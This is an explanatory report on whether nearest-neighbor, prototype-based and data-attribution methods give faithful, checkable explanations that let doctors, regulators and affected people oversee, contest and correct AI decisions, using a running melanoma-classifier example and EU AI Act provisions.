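# Exemplar-based and nearest-neighbor models as a route to overseeable AI decisions

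## What does it mean for an AI decision to rest on examples, and what does an overseer need?

Example-based methods in machine learning produce or explain a model's output using particular cases, such as a photograph, a past loan application or a paragraph of text. Some models decide by comparing each new input with a store of examples. Other methods take a trained neural network and estimate which parts of its training data shaped a given output. Researchers in both areas hope that people will find cases easier to check than millions of numerical weights. In this report, an overseer is any person or body that must check, contest or correct an AI system's decisions, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, a regulator or a court.

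### One diagnosis, four answers

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark mole, software labels it malignant, and the dermatologist wants to know why. The explanation the dermatologist can get depends on the software's design.

Software that checks moles for melanoma may store several thousand earlier photographs, each with its biopsy result. A neural network turns every photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that places images the network treats alike close together. The software computes the new mole's embedding, finds the five closest stored photographs and counts their labels. Four are melanomas, so the software outputs "malignant" and shows the five pictures on the screen. Each stored picture is an exemplar, an identifiable example that the model compares with new cases, and the whole store is the case base. The counting rule is called k-nearest-neighbor, or kNN, and here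 k is five.

A prototype network uses a much smaller set of reference points, called prototypes, which it learned in training. Each prototype corresponds to one training example or a cluster of them, often to a small patch of an image, such as the ragged border of one melanoma. The network uses the mole's similarity to each prototype to compute the score, and the dermatologist sees the patch that matched best.

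An ordinary classifier does not store its training photographs. Training uses them to adjust the classifier's weights, and afterward they may be archived or deleted. An engineer can still ask which photographs caused a given output, and by how much. Researchers call this training data attribution. One common tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates how the malignancy score would change if one photograph had slightly more or less weight in training. The dermatologist then sees the photographs with the largest estimates, which may not look much like the mole.

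A language model may cite a document as the basis for its decision. Before the model responds, software fetches documents, such as a page of a clinical guideline or a published case report, and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model might then write that a lesion is probably malignant and cite the guideline.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists built systems that decide by precedent well before deep learning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a field that grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding. They open with a physician who examines a patient, remembers another from two weeks earlier, and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution after testing it, and retain whatever may help next time.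 *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* applies the same cycle in radiology.

Some early systems, such as the legal program HYPO from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, used precedents to build and assess arguments for both sides of a dispute. This is closer to what someone contesting a decision wants than a label with five pictures beside it. Present-day nearest-neighbor classifiers resemble a simpler form of case-based reasoning that Aamodt and Plaza call instance-based reasoning. It relies on many simple cases, each little more than a row of feature values with a label, which Aamodt and Plaza would not call a typical case. Its researchers concentrated on automated learning without user involvement, and the method cannot adapt an old solution to new circumstances.

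Psychologists, meanwhile, had proposed something similar about the mind. On the exemplar view of concepts, people carry no definition of "bird"; they remember particular birds and sort new animals by likeness to them. Robert Nosofsky gave this view a mathematical form in the 1980s, the generalized context model. In its simplest version, the probability that a person puts item x in category A is

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / Σ s(x, e)

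where a runs over the remembered exemplars of A and e over the remembered exemplars of every category. The similarity s shrinks exponentially as the distance between two items grows, and the distance gives more weight to the dimensions to which the person attends. Two doctors with identical memories will therefore sort the same mole differently if one attends to color and the other to the border.

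Much of the later trouble comes from that dependence on attention. Aamodt and Plaza assume in passing that important symptoms prompted the physician's memory, "and not the patient's hair-color, say". A learned embedding offers no such assurance, because its distances reflect whatever helped the network in training. The dermatologist who sees five similar photographs does not see what made them similar.

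### Examples that decide, and examples found afterwards

The four answers may look much alike on the screen, but they respond differently when someone deletes an example and runs the software again. If an engineer removes one of the five neighbors, the sixth-closest photograph takes its place and the count can change immediately. Removing a prototype takes its term out of the score, but removing the training photograph behind the prototype changes nothing, because the network has kept the learned point. Removing an influential photograph from the archive of an ordinary classifier also changes nothing until someone retrains the network without it. That procedure, leave-one-out retraining, is the direct test of attribution to a single example. If the guideline is removed, the language model may well give the same answer from what it learned in training.

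So a vendor who tells a hospital that a diagnosis "rests on" certain examples may be claiming that the model used them to compute the diagnosis, or only that some tool found them afterwards. The second is a post hoc explanation, produced for a model that was not built to supply it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods of both kinds and shows how easily a user could mistake one for the other. For example, an engineer can attach a nearest-neighbor search to an ordinary classifier, which computes "malignant" from its weights alone. Researchers call the pair a twin system. The dermatologist sees the same grid of five photographs as before, though the classifier used none of them to compute the diagnosis.

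Whether such a grid reveals anything about the classifier depends on where the search measures distance. Distances between raw pixels reflect the data and reveal hardly anything about the model, so recent methods measure distance in the network's internal layers or weight the input features by their importance to the network. Poché and colleagues find no agreement on which choice is best. They also warn that a search may return a neighbor that the model labels differently, so the dermatologist would see a "similar" mole that the software classifies as benign. The word "prototype" is also used in two ways. Most methods in the survey pick prototypes to summarize a dataset, without reference to any model, and only some models use prototypes to make decisions.

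Attribution and retrieval do not fit neatly into this division. An influence estimate is post hoc, but it concerns a real cause, because the photograph helped set the model's weights. A photograph can be among the causes of a decision even if the hospital erased it years ago. A retrieved document is part of the model's input, but it may not have affected the answer.

Researchers distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. That finding is about plausibility, and it also points to a risk, because a convincing format will make people trust even examples that played no part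 in the decision. Faithfulness can also be partial. In an illustration the survey borrows, a person shown two objects that are both red and round may suppose that the model matched them by color when it used shape. Similarly, the five neighbors of the mole may be exactly the ones that voted and still mislead a dermatologist who guesses wrongly what they have in common.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

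Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for such decisions, developers should build models people can interpret from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. These explanations often come from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the black box. If the simpler model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ in some cases. If they agree 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are false, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether it is among them.

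Agreement on outputs would not be enough anyway, because an imitation can reach the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting re-arrest that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

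Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence for tabular data with meaningful columns, but weaker evidence for images such as photographs of moles. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin presents case-based reasoning as one form an interpretable model might take in complex domains.

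Rudin's argument applies most strongly to imitation models, because they are presented as standing in for the whole computation. Attribution involves a narrower claim, such as "Without this photograph the score would have been lower." That can be true while most of the network remains unexplained, and retraining without the photograph can test it. For attribution, Rudin's objection becomes a practical question of how often the estimates are right and whether an overseer can tell when they are wrong. Containing examples is also not enough for a model to satisfy Rudin. An overseer can see how a kNN classifier counts its neighbors, but in the dermatologist's software a neural network first determines which photographs are treated as near.

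### What an overseer has to be able to do

How faithful an explanation must be, and about what, depends on the overseer's task. Overseers have at least five tasks, and an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another.

- Predict how the system will behave on new cases. After some dozens of moles the dermatologist should have a sense of where the software is likely to fail, perhaps on darker skin or under a tattoo. Microsoft's design guidance recommends examples for this purpose, and lists among the pitfalls criteria of similarity that mean nothing to the user.
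- Notice an error in a particular decision. Often the fault lies in the input. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype one in a hundred of the entries that COMPAS requires, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.
- Contest a decision. This falls to patients, defendants and applicants as well as professionals, and they need grounds specific enough to dispute, for instance that one of the stored neighbors carries the wrong biopsy result.
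- Correct the system so that the error does not come back. A hospital can delete or relabel a bad exemplar in a case base directly. If a network absorbed the same photograph in training, the repair is harder.
- Detect a hidden or unwanted tendency that no single decision gives away. A classifier might treat surgical ink as a sign of cancer and usually be right, because doctors mark the moles that worry them.

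*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends.

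This covers noticing errors fairly well but correcting them rather poorly, since reversing one output does not change the system. Contestation falls under a separate provision. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right for affected people to obtain clear and meaningful explanations from the organization that used the system. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement, so it does not apply to a mole classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

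Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices under the later date. However, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a pending proposal that would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically reimposed them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider medical device reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies with an interest in the outcome, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

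### Looking inside the network instead

An overseer who suspected the reliance on surgical ink could look through neighbors and hope to notice that ink keeps appearing. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the internal features and computations by which a trained network produces its outputs. A feature is a property that the network's internal activity represents, such as the presence of ink, and a circuit is a connected group of features that carries out a step, such as raising the malignancy score when ink is present. To look for a property they already have in mind, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. A linear probe yields a concept direction, which is a direction in that activity that tracks the property. A sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to name the property beforehand. It rewrites the internal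 activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and people then have to work out what each feature represents, commonly by looking at the example inputs that activate it most strongly.

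## Is a nearest-neighbor classifier's explanation the same as its decision?

A nearest-neighbor classifier turns the labels of the k closest stored examples into a decision by adding up a score for each label y:

score(y) = Σ wᵢ, summed over those of the k neighbors that carry label y

The classifier outputs the label with the highest score. In the plain rule, every weight wᵢ equals 1, so a label's score is the number of neighbors that have it. In the distance-weighted form, closer neighbors get larger weights, such as wᵢ = 1/dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance to neighbor i. Nosofsky's model of human categorization uses the same kind of weighted sum.

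### A vote counted by hand

Suppose the dermatologist photographs a second mole, less clear-cut than the first. These are the closest photographs in the case base, with invented distances:

| Stored photograph | Distance | Biopsy result | Weight (1/distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | benign | 10 |
| B | 0.20 | melanoma | 5 |
| C | 0.25 | melanoma | 4 |
| D | 0.40 | melanoma | 2.5 |
| E | 0.50 | benign | 2 |
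| F (sixth, so no vote) | 0.55 | benign | 1.8 |

With k = 5 the plain rule gives three votes to two for "malignant". The weighted rule gives 12 to 11.5 for "benign", because photograph A is so close. The dermatologist therefore needs to know the voting rule as well as the five pictures.

If an engineer deletes photograph C because it is blurred, F moves into fifth place and the plain vote becomes three to two for "benign". Relabeling B after a pathologist revises the biopsy result changes the plain vote in the same way. Deleting A, which is benign, leaves the plain vote at three to two for "malignant" because its replacement, F, is also benign. But it reverses the weighted vote, which now favors "malignant" by 11.5 to 3.8.

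In a plain vote between two labels with odd k, one example can change the result only if the other k − 1 neighbors split evenly (*Computing a Data Dividend*, 2019). The first mole had four melanomas among its five neighbors, so no single deletion could have changed its diagnosis.

Once the embedding, the distance measure, k and the weights are fixed, the labels and distances of the five nearest photographs determine the output. Anyone who has those labels and distances can recompute the decision, and anyone who has the case base can check that the software did not skip a closer photograph. Rudin's complaint about explanations that disagree with the model does not apply here, because the explanation does not come from a second model.

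A nearest-neighbor classifier's explanation is the same as its decision only if the software shows every neighbor that voted. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) gives an example from a classifier of toxic language. Human raters had labeled as harmful a statement that government should not provide services "for those who cannot help themselves". The classifier labeled it "benign", even though the closest training example was labeled "harmful". Someone who saw only that example would have seen evidence against the decision. A screen can show all the neighbors when k = 5, but when k is in the hundreds, the designer has to choose between a complete list and one short enough for people to read.

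### Which cases, but not alike in what respect

Even a complete list of the neighbors doesn't show what they have in common with the new mole, because the distances combine hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to a named feature. The images could be similar because of the mole's border or color, the patient's skin, or a particular clinic's camera.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, kept the stored images the same and changed the network. They searched ImageNet's collection of about 1.28 million labeled training photographs for neighbors of pictures that contained several objects. With DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, most neighbors showed just one of the objects. With CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, the neighbors tended to combine several. The team chose these pictures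 by hand and gives no rates, but the comparison still shows that the embedding determines which images count as similar.

Some of what the distance measures is irrelevant to the task. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested networks on finding the same object among near-identical ones. With DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the closest photograph showed the right object 94.4 percent of the time overall and 85.2 percent of the time for photographers new to the collection. After controlling for the collection's size, the study attributes only 1.7 points of that gap to the photographer. The effect is small, but nobody looking at a grid of neighbors would notice it.

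Developers can train embeddings to agree better with human judgments of similarity. Su and colleagues cite work in which such training improved people's decisions, but they warn that it might also reduce accuracy. If the classifier also uses the adjusted embedding to make its decision, the explanation stays faithful and becomes easier to read. If the system uses the embedding only to select pictures for display, the explanation is post hoc.

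### How much of the work has the network already done?

Su and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could replace the last step of a language model. They fine-tuned BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large on two tasks. The first was to decide whether a statement is toxic, using 6,980 training examples from ToxiGen. The second was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 549,361 training examples from E-SNLI. They then took the activity just before each model's output step as an embedding and classified it with kNN (k = 5), a decision tree or a method called L-means.

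Accuracy hardly changed with kNN. On ToxiGen the original models scored between 80.9 and 82.8 percent, and kNN matched them or beat them by up to a percentage point. On e-SNLI the originals scored between 90.3 and 91.8 percent, and kNN stayed within 0.8 points of them. The clearest loss was in recall on ToxiGen, which matters more to a content moderator than the small change in accuracy. There, kNN on DeBERTa's embedding caught 68.3 percent of toxic statements, while the original model caught 73.9 percent.

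The L-means result suggests why the swap reduces performance so little. L-means reduces the whole training set to two or three cluster centers and gives each input the label of the nearest center, much like a crude prototype network. It lost less than three points in the worst case. On ToxiGen with DeBERTa, one cluster held 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic and 129 benign. Fine-tuning had already separated the classes before any neighbor voted. The five neighbors do produce the output, but they mostly agree because the network has placed statements it treats as toxic close together. Their vote doesn't show an overseer why the network placed a statement there.

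Su and colleagues also tested larger models, such as Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning them. kNN scored higher than the models' own zero-shot answers, with 77.2 versus 71.7 percent on ToxiGen for Llama 3. But the comparison favors kNN, which had labeled training data while the language model had none. The neighbor search ran on the outputs of a logistic regression fitted to the embedding, because searching the raw embedding could work much worse. Two statements on different subjects could therefore be neighbors merely because the regression gave them similar scores.

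### Changing a prediction by removing data

A person contesting a decision might ask which training examples would have to be removed to change it. For kNN, Su and colleagues answered this by deleting the nearest neighbor that supported the prediction, letting the next-nearest example take its place, and repeating until the vote flipped. For every test input, they found a set whose removal changed the prediction, without retraining and in under a second each on e-SNLI.

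The median set contained 211 examples on ToxiGen, about 3 percent of the training data, and 77.5 on e-SNLI. So the five displayed neighbors fully determine the output, but deleting all five would usually leave it unchanged because the next five have the same label. Proving that one neighbor has the wrong label will change the decision only in close cases like the second mole. Su and colleagues note that a large set can also indicate robustness, since the prediction does not depend on a few examples.

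kNN was compared with two earlier methods that estimate how removing training examples affects a logistic regression. On ToxiGen, those methods found a set whose removal changed the prediction for about 27 percent of inputs. On e-SNLI, they proposed sets for 90 percent of inputs, but removing those sets changed the prediction for fewer than 1 percent of all inputs. The comparison somewhat overstates kNN's advantage, because the earlier methods assume two classes and e-SNLI has three. ToxiGen's imbalanced labels probably hurt them as well.

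A more serious limit is that the embedding stayed fixed throughout. Su and colleagues had fine-tuned the networks on all the training data, including the examples they later deleted. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an example is removed from the vote, but not what the model would have done if it had never trained on that example.

### Disagreement among neighbors as a warning

Neighbors can be useful even to someone who cannot tell what makes them similar. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced a method that searches for neighbors at every layer of a network instead of only the last. For an input x and a candidate label j, it counts the neighbors that do not fit:

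α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (the number of neighbors at that layer whose label is not j)

The method then compares this count with the counts for held-out examples whose correct labels are known. The credibility of label j is the share of those examples with a count at least as high. If almost none of these examples had so little support, credibility is close to zero. The method outputs the most credible label along with its credibility.

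In their example, an attacker slightly alters a picture of a panda so that the network labels it a school bus. The picture's nearest neighbors are still pandas in the early layers, but in later layers they are buses. This switch is a warning that an ordinary classifier's output would not show, since such classifiers often assign high probability to wrong answers on altered inputs like this one.

Papernot and McDaniel report that on rotated or otherwise transformed images, and on images from classes the network had never trained on, credibility averaged below 10 percent, while the ordinary network's confidence was between 20 and 50 percent. For the dermatologist, a low score would mean the case base offers little support for any diagnosis of this mole, which is a reason to order a biopsy. The software needs extra storage and computation because it must keep and search the training data's embeddings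 at every layer.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

For images, researchers usually compare kNN with a linear classifier on the same frozen network. The linear classifier learns a weight for every number in the embedding and every class, so it can ignore the numbers that do not help. Plain kNN distances cannot. These are accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Frozen network | kNN | Linear classifier |
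|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| DINOv3, shortened training run | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| DINOv3 method, trained on ImageNet only | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Masked autoencoder, trained on ImageNet only | 31.4 | 60.3 |

The DINOv2 figures come from Geirhos and colleagues, and the next row comes from *DINOv3* (2025). The last two rows are from *Growing to See* (2026), which trained networks of the same size by two methods. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Its linear score shows that its embedding contains a good deal of information about what is in a picture, but the embedding does not put pictures of the same thing close together. For the DINO networks, the nearest-neighbor score is between one and three points lower than the linear score.

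The loss of accuracy from using kNN can be larger on unusual pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set chosen to be hard for classifiers, Geirhos and colleagues report 58.8 percent accuracy for kNN on DINOv2 and 71.3 percent for the linear classifier. On sketches, though, kNN did slightly better than the linear classifier. They also gave 50 neighbors and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, and asked it to choose the label. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose to 88.5 percent, above both simpler methods. But the neighbors were now input to a second opaque model, and nobody could recompute its answer from the list.

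Some neighbor-based models are designed for tables of data, such as loan applications or patient records. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) describes the two best known, TabR and ModernNCA. TabR finds neighbors in a learned embedding and combines their features and labels, using weights that depend on distance. ModernNCA is closer to classic kNN because it outputs a distance-weighted average of the neighbors' labels. It trains its embedding to make that average accurate.

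*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that ranks methods on many datasets, gives a tuned ModernNCA an Elo rating of 1404, compared with 1409 for XGBoost and 1475 for CatBoost, two standard tools that combine many decision trees. The 71-point gap between ModernNCA and CatBoost means that CatBoost would do better on about 60 percent of datasets. In a newer ranking from *TFM-Retouche* (2026), the three are closer, with ModernNCA at 1341, XGBoost at 1339 and CatBoost at 1364, and all are well below the top. An ensemble of several ModernNCA models scores somewhat higher, but each member has its own embedding and its own neighbors, so the ensemble has no single list of neighbors.

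Even a single ModernNCA model bases its prediction on more than five neighbors. *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the model averages over a large number of them, which helps where the data are noisy but can blur real differences elsewhere. A bank could in principle give a rejected applicant the full weighted list of neighbors, but few applicants could use it.

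More recent systems add neighbor retrieval to tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many tables. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) describes two, TabPFN-kNN and TabDPT, which fetch similar rows and feed them to the network as context. TabDPT scores 1388 in the newer ranking, level with an ensemble of CatBoost models. However, its retrieved rows are input to a network and do not vote, so they explain its output less completely than ModernNCA's neighbors explain ModernNCA's. Overall, a real vote loses a few points at most on ordinary images, and on tables it was roughly competitive with the standard tools of 2025.

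### Giving each stored example its share

An auditor may want to know which stored examples help a classifier and which harm it across many decisions. One answer comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds to every possible smaller team. For a training example z in a dataset D of N examples, *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) states it as

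φ(z) = (1/N) Σₖ [1 / C(N−1, k−1)] Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)]

Here k runs from 1 to N and is unrelated to the number of neighbors. S runs over the subsets of k − 1 other examples, C(N−1, k−1) is the number of such subsets, and v(S) measures how well a model trained on S performs. Two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and an example that never contributes gets zero.

For most models an exact answer would require training on every subset, which means 2ᴺ training runs. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, showed that plain kNN needs no such search, because only the order of the examples by distance matters. Let v(S) be the number of correct votes among the K nearest members of S, divided by K. Number the examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise.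 Then

φ(N) = c_N / N

φ(i) = φ(i+1) + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / K] × min(K, i) / i

The calculation starts at the farthest example and works inward. If the six photographs in the table are the whole case base, K = 5, and a biopsy shows that the second mole was benign, then F, E and A each get 1/6 and the three melanomas each get −1/30. The values add up to 0.4, which is the share of correct votes from the full case base (two out of five).

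F did not vote, yet it has the same Shapley value as A, the closest photograph. F gets a vote when another photograph is missing, so it would have helped in many smaller case bases. Shapley values are therefore good for judging the worth of data but may be misleading as an account of one decision. An overseer who wants to know what decided a case needs the list of voters.

Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as N log N, and Jia and colleagues tested the method on up to 10 million examples. A follow-up, *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023), describes kNN as the only commonly used model known to allow exact values to be computed efficiently. Jia and colleagues' exact method for weighted voting took time proportional to Nᴷ. Later work reduced this to roughly N² for classifiers whose weights take a limited set of values, according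 to *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026). *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) points out that each published value depends on the rest of the dataset and can leak private information about it. All these values are exact only for the vote and ignore anything an example contributed to training the embedding.

### Correcting the system by editing its cases

Geirhos and colleagues tested how far editing the stored examples can replace retraining. They added images of 64 new classes to a set of examples stored from ImageNet. Without any training, the classifier labeled about 87 percent of new images from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on the old classes changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.

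They also looked for bad examples by classifying each ImageNet training image using all the others and counting how often each neighbor contributed to a wrong answer. Deleting the images that did so most often raised accuracy from 83.6 to 83.7 percent, and giving them less weight raised it to 84.1 percent. The gains are small, but the procedure identifies specific images that a person can inspect. In one case, five reasonable-looking neighbors had four different labels. The two closest had contributed to errors before, and giving them less weight corrected the classifier's output.

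Neighbors can also show that an apparent error comes from a faulty label. Geirhos and colleagues examined errors on ImageNet-A and found that some apparently absurd predictions, such as a type of fence for an image labeled "teddy bear", looked sensible when viewed alongside the neighbors.

As in the Wrapper Boxes experiments, deleting a photograph from the case base removes its influence completely only if the embedding network never trained on it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest training the embedding on public data and keeping private data only in the case base.

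Editing the case base also cannot repair every fault. Suppose the embedding places moles marked with surgical ink close together, and most of those in the case base are melanomas. If the hospital deletes one inked melanoma, another takes its place among the nearest neighbors. Adding many inked benign moles might balance the vote, but the classifier would still be comparing moles by their ink.

### Crowded distances and examples that turn up everywhere

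Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and distances between random points in such spaces tend to be similar. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances were around 25 and none was below 20. When the candidates are almost equally far away, a little noise can change which one is nearest. A second photograph of the same mole might therefore give the dermatologist different neighbors.

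A separate problem is that some examples, called hubs, become neighbors of almost everything. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counted how often each point appeared in other points' neighbor lists in 50 real datasets. The counts generally became more lopsided as the number of dimensions rose, with a correlation of 0.62.

Modern embeddings have hubs too. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) measured them in *GICDM* using lists of five neighbors. For ImageNet in a 4,096-dimensional DINOv3 embedding, the most frequent 1 percent of images appeared 8 times as often as the average image, and 20 percent of images never appeared. For DINOv2, with 1,024 dimensions, the figures were 4.4 times and 10 percent. Without hubs, the most frequent 1 percent would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and less than 1 percent of images would never appear.

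Hubs are easiest to explain for points scattered around a center. In many dimensions, two random points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the center, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is about the sum of their squared distances from the center. A point slightly closer to the center is therefore slightly closer to all the other points. Hubs need regions where the data are denser, which real data almost always have. Salvy and colleagues show that points spread evenly over a sphere produce no hubs in any number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating hubs as a generic result of high-dimensional geometry, whatever the distribution of the data.

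DINOv3 reaches 84.6 percent with kNN despite its hubs, so hubs do not ruin accuracy, but they do affect oversight. A hub may appear beside a mole without resembling it in any way that matters. A wrong label on a hub affects many diagnoses, which also makes hubs attractive to anyone who wants to tamper with the case base. Correcting the label of a photograph that never appears in any list changes no diagnoses. A hospital can find both the hubs and the photographs that never appear by counting how often each photograph is listed, and should probably check the hubs' labels first.

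Engineers can also reduce hubs by rescaling distances. The method that worked best in Salvy and colleagues' comparison gives each stored example a correction factor, which makes examples in crowded regions count as farther away. On average across several datasets and embeddings, it cut the hub measure from 8.8 to 1.7 and the share of images that never appeared from 20 percent to almost zero. The software multiplies each distance by the stored factor before it picks the neighbors, so an overseer also needs those factors to recompute the vote.

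## Do prototype networks decide for the reasons they show?

Prototype networks compare parts of images instead of whole ones, which narrows down what two similar moles have in common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*, and tested it mainly on photographs of birds. In their example, ProtoPNet labels a bird a red-bellied woodpecker. The explanation matches the bird's head, marked with a box, to the head of a woodpecker from the training data, with a similarity of 6.5 points. It also matches the wings, for 4.4 points.

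The points add up to the decision. But the pictures also suggest that the bird got those points because its head looks like the head in the prototype, and tests have supported that claim much less.

### From patches to points

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds the embedding of one patch of the photograph, and a prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The software computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patch embeddings, then converts it into a similarity:

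similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The tiny constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The prototype's score for the photograph is its similarity to the best-matching of the 49 patches. For each class, the software then multiplies every prototype's score by its weight for that class and adds up the results.

Suppose the dermatologist's software had only four prototypes, two for each diagnosis. With ε = 0.0001 and invented distances, a third mole might produce these scores:

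| Prototype | Class | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged border | melanoma | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Blue-gray area | melanoma | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Even brown mesh | benign | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Smooth edge | benign | 0.25 | 1.61 |

If every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, melanoma gets 5.03 points and benign gets 4.01, so the software outputs "malignant". Anyone with the table can check the sum and see that the ragged border decided the case, since melanoma would have only 1.10 points without it. But a person has to look at the patches and supply the names in the first column, because the model doesn't contain them.

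A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, so a screen that shows the best three matches leaves out nearly all of the weighted similarity scores that the network adds up to reach its output. One response is to give an abductive explanation, a set of facts that guarantees the output. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends this approach to prototype networks with different similarity measures.

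### How a prototype becomes a real patch

Chen and colleagues gave the network only the species of each bird. Nobody marked heads or wings, so training has to find useful parts by itself. In the first stage, it adjusts the image network and the prototypes together to minimize

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two added terms. For each training image, the clustering term Clst takes the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own class, and averages these distances over all images. Minimizing it pulls patches and prototypes of the same class together. The separation term Sep is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign, so minimizing it pushes them apart. During this stage a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A benign mole with a patch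 close to a melanoma prototype therefore loses benign points, which gives training another reason to move them apart.

So far the prototypes are points in the embedding space, and no picture corresponds to them exactly. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. After projection, the numbers the model uses in its comparison come from the woodpecker's head shown on the screen. A final stage adjusts only the class weights and pushes the negative ones toward zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a melanoma because it does not look benign".

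Projection moves every prototype, so it could change the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that small moves leave a correct prediction unchanged if its lead over the runner-up is at least

2m · log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The product in the brackets is always above 2. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must therefore exceed 13.8 points, more than twice what the woodpecker's head earned. The mole in the table would need a lead of about 2.8 points and has 1.0. The theorem protects only very clear cases, and for the rest developers have to measure accuracy before and after projection.

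On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. The largest loss was with ResNet-152, where accuracy fell from 81.5 to 78.0 percent. With VGG-19, the prototypes raised accuracy from 75.1 to 78.0 percent. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8 percent, but an overseer would then have 30 prototypes per species to inspect.

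### Patches that match for the network but not for people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that ProtoPNets trained on the same bird pictures can place patches close together in the embedding when they look different to people, and far apart when they look alike. They call this a semantic gap. It matters because someone who looks at a matched pair will assume that people and the network agree about which patches are alike.

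In one experiment, researchers started with a sensible match, such as a prototype head matched to a bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would make the network match the prototype to a different part of the image. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. The network still labeled the bird correctly, but in one example it matched the prototype head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

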